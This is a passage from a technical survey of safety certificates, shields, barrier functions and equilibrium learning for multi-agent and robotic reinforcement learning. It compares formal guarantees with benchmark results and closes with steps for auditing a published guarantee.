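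These results are worst-case limits on computation, and many individual games are easier. Other theorems limit learning rules regardless of computing power. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that for some games no learning dynamics converge to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Their main example is a variant of rock, paper, scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategy pairs has no hole, so drawing every starting point into the loop would be like pulling a drum skin onto its rim without tearing it. That is topologically impossible, so some starting points must end up elsewhere.

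The theorem covers continuous, deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies, so it does not exclude rules that use randomness or memory. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria, with errors up to about 0.09 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) clarifies how much this rules out. The loop of equilibria depends on coincidences in the rewards that almost all games lack, and the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, the trivial rule of picking one Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game, but computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium has steps that are hard to compute, unless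 every PPAD problem is easy. They proved that two families of rules are hard to compute, but the conjecture is still open.

### Regularised policy gradients

Recent work on two-player zero-sum games tries to make the last policy converge by penalising each player for moving away from a reference strategy. In the game $f = xy$, suppose the reference is (1, 1) and each player pays 0.1 times the squared distance between its own number and 1. With steps of 0.1, simultaneous gradient updates now spiral inwards but settle at about (0.23, −0.15) instead of the true equilibrium at (0, 0).

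Several methods therefore work in rounds, using the result of one round as the reference for the next. In the example, the distance from the true equilibrium falls from 1.41 to 0.28 after the first round, 0.054 after the second and 0.011 after the third.

Yu and colleagues prove that a measure of distance to equilibrium falls in every round of the idealised version of NashPG, but they give no rate. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves each round exactly and evaluates the whole game tree, which the practical version does not do. R-NaD, an earlier method that also works in rounds, has a similar gap between theorem and practice.

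A convergence rate can be proved under stronger assumptions. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Games like poker have so many states that even polynomial time may be too long.

The paper's own method, VRPO, reduces noise in the gradient estimates by averaging over the possible future actions instead of relying on the sampled ones. In most single-agent problems, this noise fades as the policy learns and becomes less random, but equilibrium policies often stay random, so the noise persists. In mid-sized games, VRPO lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with other tuned methods. The accompanying theorem is about the accuracy of the gradient estimates and does not prove that training converges.

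### From a theorem to a trained policy

A convergence theorem certifies the policy obtained after finitely many steps only if the theorem gives a rate with known constants and the training run meets its assumptions. For instance, if a theorem guarantees that the last policy's exploitability is at most $50/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, then it is at most 0.05 after a million updates. Reducing this bound to 0.005 would take 100 million updates.

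Deep reinforcement learning rarely meets these conditions, so a convergence theorem is mainly useful for choosing a training method. To obtain a certificate, the developer should freeze the exact policy that will run, including any averaging over stored agents, and bound its exploitability or Nash gap directly, as in the previous section.

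## Guaranteeing safety when other agents learn or attack

A safety proof can stop being valid when other agents change their behaviour. Suppose an engineer computes a shield for a delivery robot from data on how often cyclists cut in front of it. If the cyclists learn that the robot always brakes, they may cut in more often, making the shield's probabilities wrong. The engineer can either prove safety against everything other agents could do, or obtain commitments from them and prove safety assuming they keep those commitments.

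### Safety as a game against a disturbance

As in the reachability analysis described earlier, worst-case safety is a zero-sum game between the controller and a disturbance, which now stands for all other agents as well as wind and model error. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe how to solve this game. For a period of $T$ seconds, its value function amounts to

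$$V(x) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \sup_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{0 \le t \le T} h_S\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $h_S$ is the safety margin, $u(\cdot)$ is the controller's sequence of actions, and $\gamma$ is the disturbance's rule for responding to them. From any state with $V(x) \ge 0$, the controller can stay safe against every disturbance within the stated limits.

The disturbance can depend on the controller's current action. In the earlier security game, an intruder who could see the guard's choice first would always enter the unguarded gate, and the catch rate would fall from 1/3 to zero. A guarantee computed under this assumption therefore holds even against an opponent who reacts instantly.

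For example, suppose a pursuer chases a drone along a straight line. The drone can accelerate away at up to 1 m/s², the pursuer can accelerate towards it at up to 0.6 m/s², and the gap $r$ must stay at 1 m or more. Let $w$ be the speed at which the gap is closing. Both players do best to accelerate fully, so $w$ falls by 0.4 m/s every second. The gap shrinks by $w^2/(2 \times 0.4)$ before it stops closing. With no time limit, this gives

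$$V(r, w) = r - 1 - \frac{w^2}{0.8} \quad \text{for } w > 0, \qquad V(r, w) = r - 1 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the drone needs a gap of at least 6 m. At a gap of 5 m, $V = -1$ and the pursuer can break the limit whatever the drone does. If the pursuer could only coast, a gap of 3 m would be enough.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (Hui, Kam and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a satellite that must avoid an uncooperative one in the same circular orbit. The satellite starts an evasive manoeuvre before it enters the set of states from which the other could force a collision. Using relative positions and speeds reduces the problem from eight variables to four. The guarantee applies to a linear model that leaves out motion perpendicular to the orbital plane. The published value function also reverses the players' roles,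 so the controlled satellite minimises its own safety margin. Engineers would do better to use the formula from Bansal and colleagues.

### When the worst case leaves no safe action

If the pursuer can accelerate as fast as the drone, it can prevent the closing speed from falling. The drone then has no safe action once the gap starts to close, however large the gap is.

The same problem arises in traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles. If they all move in, the car cannot avoid a collision, so no controller is safe against every possible behaviour. Pranger and Könighofer extend their shielding library to games in which the agents outside a protected group act as adversaries, but a shield would not help the surrounded car. All of the car's actions have a worst-case risk of 1, so the library's fallback to the least risky actions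 would block nothing.

A useful guarantee has to assume something about other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each RSS rule combines a condition that a car can check instantly with a response, such as braking, that keeps the car safe from then on if other drivers behave as assumed.

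Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, one behind the other, and the rear car can brake at 5 m/s². If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 40 m plus the distance it covers before it starts to brake. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels another 25 m before it stops, so the 40 m falls to 15 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the RSS rules for driving along a lane do not collide. This guarantee is weaker than worst-case safety. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that an RSS car should never cause an accident, but others can still crash into it.

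### Two correct proofs and a collision

Assumptions about other agents introduce a different risk. Suppose two suppliers each build a car that drives through a crossing without slowing down, and each proves that its car never collides there, assuming that the other vehicle yields. Both proofs are correct, but when the two cars meet at the crossing, neither yields and they crash.

An assume-guarantee contract makes these assumptions explicit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a triple $(V, A, G)$, where $V$ is a set of variables, $A$ is the behaviour the agent assumes of its environment, and $G$ is the behaviour it guarantees in return. A contract is compatible if some environment satisfies the assumption, and consistent if some agent can fulfil the contract. Both cars' contracts pass these tests, since a yielding vehicle is possible.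 The engineer also has to check that each car's assumption follows from the other car's guarantee.

This check can fail if the promises are circular. Suppose each car promises to stay out of the crossing if the other stays out. If both cars enter, neither has broken its promise, because each promise applies only when the other car stays out.

One solution is to put the agents in order and let each rely only on guarantees from agents before it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) attributes this method to earlier work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling. Another solution is induction over time, where each agent must meet its guarantee at the next step if all agents have met theirs so far. If all the guarantees hold at the start, they also hold at the first step, then at the second, and so on.

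### Contract-based shields

If each car's shield allowed only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, both cars would wait at the crossing forever. A central controller could let one of them go, but it would have to communicate with both cars at every step. If the second car promises to wait, the first can go without communication. Adalat and colleagues turn such promises into shields.

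1. Propose a promise for each agent. Together, the promises must imply the safety requirement for the whole team.
2. Extend a finite model of the environment so that each state also records whether any promise has been broken.
3. Discard the states with a broken promise. Then discard every state in which it is impossible to give each agent a non-empty list of actions so that all combinations of listed actions lead only to remaining states. Repeat until nothing changes.
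4. If the starting state remains, certify the contract and give each agent its lists.

At the crossing, the first car's list can contain "go" and "wait" if the second car's list contains only "wait". If both lists contained both actions, one of the four combinations, "go" and "go", would cause a crash, so the computation would reject that pair of lists.

The main theorem is that if every agent always chooses from its own list, all the promises and the team's safety requirement hold forever. The proof uses induction over time and does not depend on how the agents learn, so it covers training as well as deployment. The proof requires a finite model that includes every outcome relevant to safety. Each agent must also be able to work out its list from its own observations, and must obey its shield. A human driver has no shield, so the model would have to include everything the driver might do.

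The method certifies a library of contracts before training. During training, the agents try different contracts and favour those that earn the most reward. They may switch only between episodes, because a switch during an episode could leave the team in a state that the new contract does not cover. Adalat and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if some contract in the library allows the best safe policy, the team can earn as much with the library as with any safe policy. They do not prove that the agents will find that contract.

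They tested the method on six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents. The last column shows whether ordinary separate shields, which don't use promises, could enforce the same requirement.

| Task | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Separate shields possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars keeping a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Trains avoiding deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Agents loading food together | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
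| Agents keeping routes clear on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots giving way | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Runner passing through held doors | 2 | 1 | No |

In the last task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders might step off their plates, a shield has to keep the runner away from the doors. If they promise to stay, the shield can let the runner through. The search considered only two contracts for this task, so the result is weak evidence that the method can discover such promises.

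Where separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with separate shields, and their result was close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Finding a contract would be much harder for larger teams. With 100 candidate promises per agent, two agents have 10,000 possible contracts and five agents have ten billion.

### Local certificates for many agents

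A single certificate for a large group is impractical because it depends on the state of every agent. For 50 vehicles, each with a position and a speed, it would have 100 inputs. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, instead give each agent its own barrier function $h_i$, which depends only on the agent and its neighbours. With one vehicle ahead and one behind, it has six inputs. The controllers must satisfy

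$$\dot h_i \ge \sum_{j} \mu_{ij}\, h_j, \qquad \mu_{ij} \ge 0 \text{ for } j \ne i,$$

where the sum covers the agent itself and its current neighbours. Suppose all the barrier functions start at zero or above, and one of them falls to zero. Its own term in the sum is then zero and the others are not negative, so it cannot fall further. No agent can therefore be the first to become unsafe.

To show that the agents reach their goals, Zhou and colleagues use a Lyapunov function $V_i$ for each agent. For two vehicles, suppose that

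$$\dot V_1 \le -2V_1 + V_2, \qquad \dot V_2 \le V_1 - 2V_2.$$

Adding these shows that $V_1 + V_2$ falls at a rate at least equal to its own value, so both vehicles converge to their goals exponentially. If each vehicle affected the other three times as strongly, the sum could grow and the certificate would fail.

Certificates for a small system can also apply to a larger one with the same local structure. For example, a car in the middle of a five-car platoon has the same kind of neighbours as one in a 50-car platoon. Zhou and colleagues tested their method in simulations of vehicle platoons and groups of robots.

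The difficulty then depends on the number of neighbours instead of the size of the group. A robot with four state variables and ten neighbours still has a barrier function with 44 inputs. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that systems with many variables or incomplete observations remain the main obstacle to scaling such certificates. An assessor should also check that the value of $h_i$ does not jump below zero when a neighbour comes into range, since its inputs then change suddenly.

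### Equilibrium and safety are independent

Safety and zero exploitability do not imply each other. In the security game, suppose the robot has to cross a staff walkway to reach the south gate, with a 1% risk of a collision on each trip. The equilibrium strategy guards the south gate in two thirds of rounds, so it causes a collision in about 0.67% of rounds. Its exploitability is still zero because the reward counts only catches.

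A robot that always guards the north gate never causes a collision, but its exploitability is 1/3, the highest possible in this game.

A safety limit changes the best achievable result. If the robot may cause a collision in at most 0.2% of rounds, it can guard the south gate at most 20% of the time. At 20%, it catches 80% of northern intruders and 10% of southern ones, so it guarantees a catch rate of 10%, compared with 33% without the limit. This strategy has an exploitability of 0.23 relative to the game without the limit, but no strategy within the limit can guarantee a higher catch rate. Anyone reporting exploitability should therefore state whether the value used for comparison accounts for the safety limit.

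### Constrained games and generalised Nash equilibrium

A constrained Markov game adds safety limits to a Markov game. When agents share a limit, the strategies open to each one depend on what the others do. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of joint policies that respect the limits. A joint policy $\pi^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_i \text{ with } (\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \in \mathcal{F}.$$

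In a generalised Nash equilibrium, all players respect the limits, and no player can gain by deviating alone without breaking one. Such an equilibrium may still perform poorly. Suppose two machines share a 10 kW circuit, and their team earns 3 for each kilowatt the first uses and 1 for each kilowatt the second uses. If the second machine takes all 10 kW, the team earns 10. This is an equilibrium because the first machine cannot use any power without overloading the circuit, and the team would earn less if the second used less. However, the team would earn 30 if the first machine took all the power.

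*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave the first guarantee for learning an equilibrium of a constrained Markov game in a finite number of steps. Its constraints limit expected total costs. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require safety in every state the agents visit, but consider only agents that share one reward.

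The algorithm gives each agent a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy, which pursues it. In each round, the agents first improve their safety policies one at a time. The algorithm then finds the states from which these policies stay safe forever. Inside this set, the agents improve their task policies one at a time, using only actions that keep the next state in the set, given the others' current choices. Outside the set, they follow their safety policies. With four agents and ten actions each, an update compares 40 individual actions in each state instead of 10,000 joint ones.

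An agent always has an allowed action inside the set, because the current joint action is safe and the agent can keep its own part. Li and Azizan prove that the algorithm converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium if it evaluates every policy exactly and there are finitely many states and actions.

An algorithm that updates one agent at a time can miss safe behaviour. Suppose two robots carry a pane of glass towards a pillar, and the pane survives only if both steer left. If both robots' initial policies are to go straight ahead, neither can save the pane by changing course alone. The algorithm therefore treats the state as unsafe, although a safe joint action exists.

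The safety test is also sensitive to small errors. The algorithm discounts future safety margins, so every state that stays safe forever has a value of exactly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that leads to a violation of size 1 after 1,000 steps has a value of about −0.00004. A neural network probably can't distinguish that value from zero, although an exact calculation can. Li and Azizan note that their method also works with other forms of discounting.

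They acknowledge that the theorem does not carry over to MADAC, their version with neural networks. They tested MADAC on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. It earned much more reward than two earlier methods with safety constraints, and its final policies had no more violations than theirs. HAPPO, an unconstrained algorithm designed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, violated the limits heavily in all six tests. On one of the robots, MADAC also broke the speed limit early in training, before it learned to slow down. The results are therefore evidence that MADAC learns safer behaviour, but they do not guarantee safety during training or deployment.

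## Comparing the certificate with observed behaviour

A proof and a test record can disagree in three ways. If the proof allows more failures than anyone observes, researchers should tighten the analysis. If a system fails although it has a certificate, they should look for the false assumption. If a system without a certificate, such as the networks trained with MADAC, does well in its tests, they should search for failures that the tests missed.

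### When the proof allows more failures than tests show

An attack is a search for starting states and disturbances that make the system fail. Every failure it finds is real, so the system's worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found, and a proof limits how much worse it can be.

Suppose an engineer divides a robot's starting region into 1,000 equal boxes. A verifier proves that the robot is safe from every point in 950 of them, whatever the allowed disturbances do. In 10 of the other 50 boxes, an attack finds a starting point from which the robot can fail. Then

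$$1\% \;\le\; \text{share of boxes with a failing start} \;\le\; 5\%.$$

The engineer can try to prove the remaining 40 undecided boxes safe or search them for failures. If the verifier splits each box into four and proves 120 of the 160 pieces safe, the unproved area shrinks to the equivalent of 20 boxes, or 2% of the region. If a stronger attack instead finds failures in 30 of the 40 boxes, the lower end rises to 4%, which means the original proof was nearly tight.

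The upper and lower limits must apply to the same quantity. If the robot starts at a random point in the region, its probability of failure is also at most 5%. But a random start may have almost no chance of landing on ten isolated failing points, so the attack gives no useful lower limit on that probability. Random runs do give one. If 200 of 20,000 random starts end in failure, for example, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at least about 0.9% under the test's disturbances.

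The attack must also stay within the limits in the certificate, but it should be free to use the full range they allow. For example, a certificate may cover wind that blows in the worst direction at every moment. Ordinary wind hardly ever does this, so ordinary flights will show fewer failures than the proof allows, even if the proof is perfectly tight. An attacker who controls the simulated wind can tell a tight proof from a loose one. If such an attack finds failures in 7% of the boxes when the certificate allows 5%, either an assumption or the checker is wrong.

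Several results from earlier sections allow a comparison of this kind, although most of the observed values come from ordinary runs or exact calculations.

| Method | Quantity | Observed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based filter | Probability of a violation, ten tasks | None by the end of training | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Prashant and Easwaran's walking robot | Probability of an unsafe run | At least 0.09 | 0.18 |
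| Thomas and colleagues' policy improvement, car on a hill | Probability of accepting a worse policy | Below 0.6% | 5% |
| Li and Huang's certificate, modified Leduc poker | Nash gap | Exact value | Typically 1.4 times the exact value |

The upper and lower bounds on worst-case loss are close together for poker because a computer can still search the whole game. For the defended Go programs, trained attackers provide a lower bound, but the only known upper bound is the largest loss the rules permit.

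### When a certified system fails

A certificate has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe". When a certified system fails, either an assumption was false or the check was wrong. Of the possible causes, researchers have demonstrated rounding errors directly, but sensing errors and delays appear mostly as stated assumptions whose effects an engineer has to calculate.

In the earlier tests of robust shielding, shields that treated estimated transition probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when data was limited. Each shield was calculated correctly for the estimated model, but the agent's actual environment had different dynamics.

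A proof covers only the specified property, which may be the wrong one. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, using a barrier function that measures the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. A perfect proof for this barrier would show that the robot never stubs its toe, but the robot could still slip or fall backwards.

Driving benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), none of the policies for a simulated racing car completed even one stage of the route, and lower cost largely reflected a shorter distance driven. A certificate that limited collision cost would hold even for a car that never moved.

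A filter computes its safety margin from the estimated state, so faulty sensing can make the margin wrong. If the estimate puts the robot 5 cm further from a wall than it really is, the robot is already 2 cm past its limit when the filter computes a margin of 3 cm.

Finite models have the same problem. The shielding library of Pranger and Könighofer requires the user to write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. If this function mistook the corridor for the dock in the earlier staircase example, the shield would let the robot advance onto the wet floor, because it allows every action in the dock. The library's own grid worlds avoid this risk because the software generates the model from the environment, but this option isn't available for a camera-based robot.

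**Delays and control steps.** Many barrier proofs assume continuous control. Yang and colleagues analyse what happens when a computer acts every $\Delta t$ seconds instead. For a simple model in which the controller sets the velocity directly, they prove that the barrier value after $k$ steps satisfies

$$h(q_k) \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) \;-\; \frac{\mu}{\alpha\,\Delta t},$$

where $q_k$ is the position, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the filter lets the robot approach the boundary, and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating the barrier as a straight line during one step. The last term is the price of acting in steps. With $\Delta t = 0.005$ seconds, $\alpha = 1$ per second and an error of 0.1 mm, it equals 2 cm, so the robot may end up 2 cm inside the forbidden area. The term shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter.

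The bound also covers only the moments at which the controller acts, and it assumes the robot stays in a bounded region. It leaves out any delay between measurement and action. A robot moving at 1 m/s that reacts 0.1 seconds late travels an extra 10 cm, which the designer has to add to the safety margin.

**Checks on a finite grid.** Some methods evaluate a certificate's condition at grid points and infer that it holds everywhere. This is valid only if the quantity being checked can't fall far enough between points to violate the condition. Suppose a quantity must stay above zero, changes by at most 5 per metre, and has a value of 0.02 at grid points 1 cm apart. Halfway between two points, it could have fallen by 0.025, to −0.005. If the points were 5 mm apart and the values were the same, it could not reach zero between them, but with six state variables, halving the spacing multiplies the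 number of points by 64.

PS2-RL needs a similar allowance because its software checks a simulated recovery at only a finite number of moments. The LLM2Cert comparison shows that such details matter. Earlier methods had verified 19 problems under their own conditions, some of which allowed a tolerance or skipped a small area. Only 11 of these problems passed under the exact conditions.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that contradicted a verifier's results about a trained network. They found such inputs because the verifier did not account for rounding errors.

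Szász and colleagues built their misleading networks around simple sums. In single precision, a computer can't represent $2^{24} + 1$, so it evaluates $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ as 0, while in double precision it gets 1. They hid a sum like this inside a classifier of handwritten digits and used the result as a switch. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

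Another of their switches depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor with the same software, accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the classifier processed ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches, although that order switch did not trigger in any of the eight computing environments in the study.

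These classifiers were sabotaged on purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces such a fault. The results do show that a certificate can be worthless against a dishonest supplier unless it specifies the hardware, the precision and the order of operations. In a deterministic environment, a verifier that follows the same order and rounding rules can again be sound.

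### When a system without a certificate looks safe

Lagrangian methods are the usual example of safe learning without a certificate for the final policy. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the most common, adds the adjustable cost penalty described earlier to a standard policy-gradient algorithm. How safe it appears depends heavily on how a benchmark counts violations.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian had the best safety record, meeting the cost limit in 23 of the 24 settings. But the limit applied to the average cost per episode, whereas other benchmarks count episodes individually.

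| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Result for PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| CRAX | Average cost below 25 | 23 of 24 settings |
| MetaDrive, light traffic | Cost of the episode at most 25 | 82.0% of episodes |
| MetaDrive, medium traffic | Cost of the episode at most 25 | 67.2% of episodes |
| MetaDrive, dense traffic | Cost of the episode at most 25 | 60.8% of episodes |
| Bullet, car reaching a goal | Cost of the episode at most 25 | 79.2% of episodes |
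| Safety Gymnasium, seven tasks | No cost at all | 45% to 86% of episodes |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison of the criteria. The MetaDrive and Bullet figures come from Tetteh and Fleming, who also counted catastrophes, which they define as episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit of 25. In dense traffic, 31.6% of episodes were catastrophes. The average cost was therefore above 31.6 even if the other episodes had no cost, so PPO-Lagrangian exceeded even the weaker limit on average cost. The same argument applies in medium traffic, where 26.0% were catastrophes. The test scenarios came from the training pool, so unfamiliar roads can't explain these results.

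The Safety Gymnasium figures come from *SB-TRPO*, in which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit to zero. They argue that a positive limit makes little sense when any cost represents a catastrophe. A zero limit is hard for Lagrangian methods because the penalty can only rise. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too high, the policy becomes overly conservative and cannot recover.

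SB-TRPO, the method proposed by Wagner and colleagues, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available among nearby policies, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. In finite problems that have a zero-cost policy, an idealised version provably converges to zero cost. The practical version, which uses neural networks, completed between 66% and 79% of episodes without a violation on the four hardest navigation tasks. The proof covers only the idealised version, so it does not certify these networks. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

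A single safety figure can also mislead by hiding how often a method exceeds its cost budget or by how much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on a simulated four-legged robot. A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, but both had an average excess cost of about 2.2 per episode because A-Lag's violations were larger, at about 12 over budget compared with about 6 for Safe AD. On another robot, A-Lag had the lower average cost but went over budget more often. A report should therefore give both the violation rate and the size of the violations.

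A policy can also appear safe because it does little. Tetteh and Fleming added a reward based on an image-recognition model, and catastrophes in dense traffic fell from 31.6% to 19.4% of episodes. However, 28.6% of the new policies' episodes had zero cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% before, so part of the improvement may have come from cars driving less. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, the safest method on the two goal-reaching tasks avoided violations in 88% and 89% of episodes but earned negative reward on both.

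Results also vary between training runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of policies with the same settings, the catastrophe rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval on a method's average score was typically about ±90% with two training runs and ±22% with five. A difference between methods based on two or three runs may therefore be due to chance.

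### Atari agents that scored well

An older study shows how much average scores can leave out. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, such as "the duck avoids the cars". They generated every run that six of the best agents then available could produce after each game's possible random starts. A single bad run was enough to refute a property.

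There were 24 properties that all six agents violated and only four that all six satisfied. Those four were so easy that an agent choosing random actions satisfied them more than half the time. How hard a property would be for a person poorly predicted whether the agents would satisfy it. Some agents satisfied the requirement never to die, while many broke simple rules such as staying within bounds.

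Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that checked all sequences of actions for a limited number of steps ahead and blocked actions that could lead to a violation. With the shield, every agent satisfied all the properties that need no planning. The agents still failed to satisfy some harder properties, because the shield cannot detect a danger beyond its search limit until it may be too late to avoid it.

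### Removing the filter after training

CBF-RL is a stronger case for uncertified policies. Yang and colleagues filter the policy's actions during training and reward it for proposing actions that the filter would accept. They then remove the filter, expecting the policy to have learned to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

They tested this on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal.

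| Training | With the filter in use | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training. It had learned to rely on the corrections, like the hovercraft and drone policies discussed earlier. The safety reward prevented most of this dependence and accounts for nearly all of the success without the filter. Training with both the filter and the reward succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 91.9% with the reward alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When random disturbances affected the agent's motion, training with both had a clear advantage, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

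The same approach worked on a physical robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid. Without a filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs with risers of up to 0.3 m. With a policy trained without the safety components, it caught its feet on the high stairs and stumbled. Yang and colleagues left out the filter because noisy state estimates and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid. A filter with a badly wrong position estimate could itself cause a fall.

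Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the best policy in the navigation task from 1.0% to 7.3%. It also removes the filter's guarantee, so safety depends on the network choosing safe actions in every state, including states that training never reached, and nobody has proved that it does. The hardware tests are demonstrations without a measured failure rate. They support the claim that the robot can climb such stairs but provide no useful upper bound on how often it would fall.

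### Small proofs and clean records

Critics say that certificates cover only small or idealised systems, and there is considerable evidence for this. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their library must list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. In *CBF-RL*, the policy controls 12 leg joints, but the barrier for climbing stairs uses only the position of one foot, so a proof about that foot leaves out balance, friction and motor limits. On this view, an engineer learns more from thousands of realistic tests than from a theorem about an idealised system.

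Critics of testing reply that a clean record is weak evidence against rare failures, because showing that a failure is rare enough can take millions of runs. The Atari agents had impressive average scores but still broke simple rules. Testing also covers only the situations the testers thought to include.

A small model is enough when it contains everything that matters for the hazard, as in the staircase example. Giacobbe and colleagues could even check complete games, because the game's emulator served as an exact model. So a system's size matters less than whether someone can accurately model the part its safety depends on. An accurate model seems achievable for a robot floor and a staircase. For a humanoid in contact with worn, uneven steps, there may be no model with a proven error bound, in which case tests are the main evidence.

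Proofs and tests have different weaknesses. If a proof relies on a false model, more computation won't correct it, but a single real run that leaves the predicted region can show that the model is wrong. Repeating ordinary tests is unlikely to reveal a failure that needs an unusual combination of events, but a proof covers that combination if the model includes it. An engineer should therefore use some tests to check the certificate's assumptions rather than use them all to repeat the task.

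### Checking a certificate while the system runs

When a full proof takes too much computation, a monitor like the one in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* is a partial remedy, because it checks far fewer states. With 100 grid points per state variable, a six-variable state space has $10^{12}$ points to check, while a single path across it has about 100. The exact path isn't known in advance, so the monitor checks a cone of states around it.

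For a neural barrier function, each check works as follows.

1. Compute all states that the system could reach within the lookahead period, given the known limits on its control inputs.
2. If none is unsafe, continue.
3. Otherwise, find the part of the barrier's boundary that lies between the current state and the unsafe states.
4. Verify the barrier's conditions on that part and its neighbours. Networks with ReLU activations are linear on each piece, so this is quick.
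5. If a condition fails, warn the operator or switch to a fail-safe.

The guarantee depends on timing. If the monitor observes the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fail-safe takes $h$ seconds, each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds and finish within $\varepsilon$ seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that takes 5 seconds, the monitor has 0.1 seconds to verify the next 5.2 seconds.

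In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. A strict guarantee would also need a limit on how long the slowest check could take. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier produced no result within two hours, but the monitor found violations of the barrier's conditions during operation.

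Over 323 simulated runs with that network, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the certificate is invalid somewhere in the predicted region, not that the satellite is about to enter an unsafe state, because the certificate can still hold along the path that the satellite takes. Looking further ahead therefore gives more warning but interrupts more runs that would have ended safely.

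Monitoring still needs a model, because the predicted region comes from one. If the real system can move faster than the model allows, it can leave the region unnoticed. The fail-safe also needs its own proof, and it may have too little time to work if the system is already close to the boundary.

### Auditing a published guarantee

An assessor can work through a published guarantee in the following order. The early steps need only the paper and a calculator, and they can make the later, more laborious steps unnecessary.

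1. **Write the claim as one sentence.** Include the object, property, starting states, disturbances, time span and probability. If the publication leaves one out, ask the supplier for it before going further.
2. **Match the object to the product.** Compare the network weights, filter, control rate, numerical precision and batch size with those in the proof. If the proof includes a filter and the product does not, the certificate doesn't apply.
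3. **Look for an empty or useless claim.** Confirm that the certified starting set contains the states from which the system will start, and that the bound is strict enough to matter for the task.
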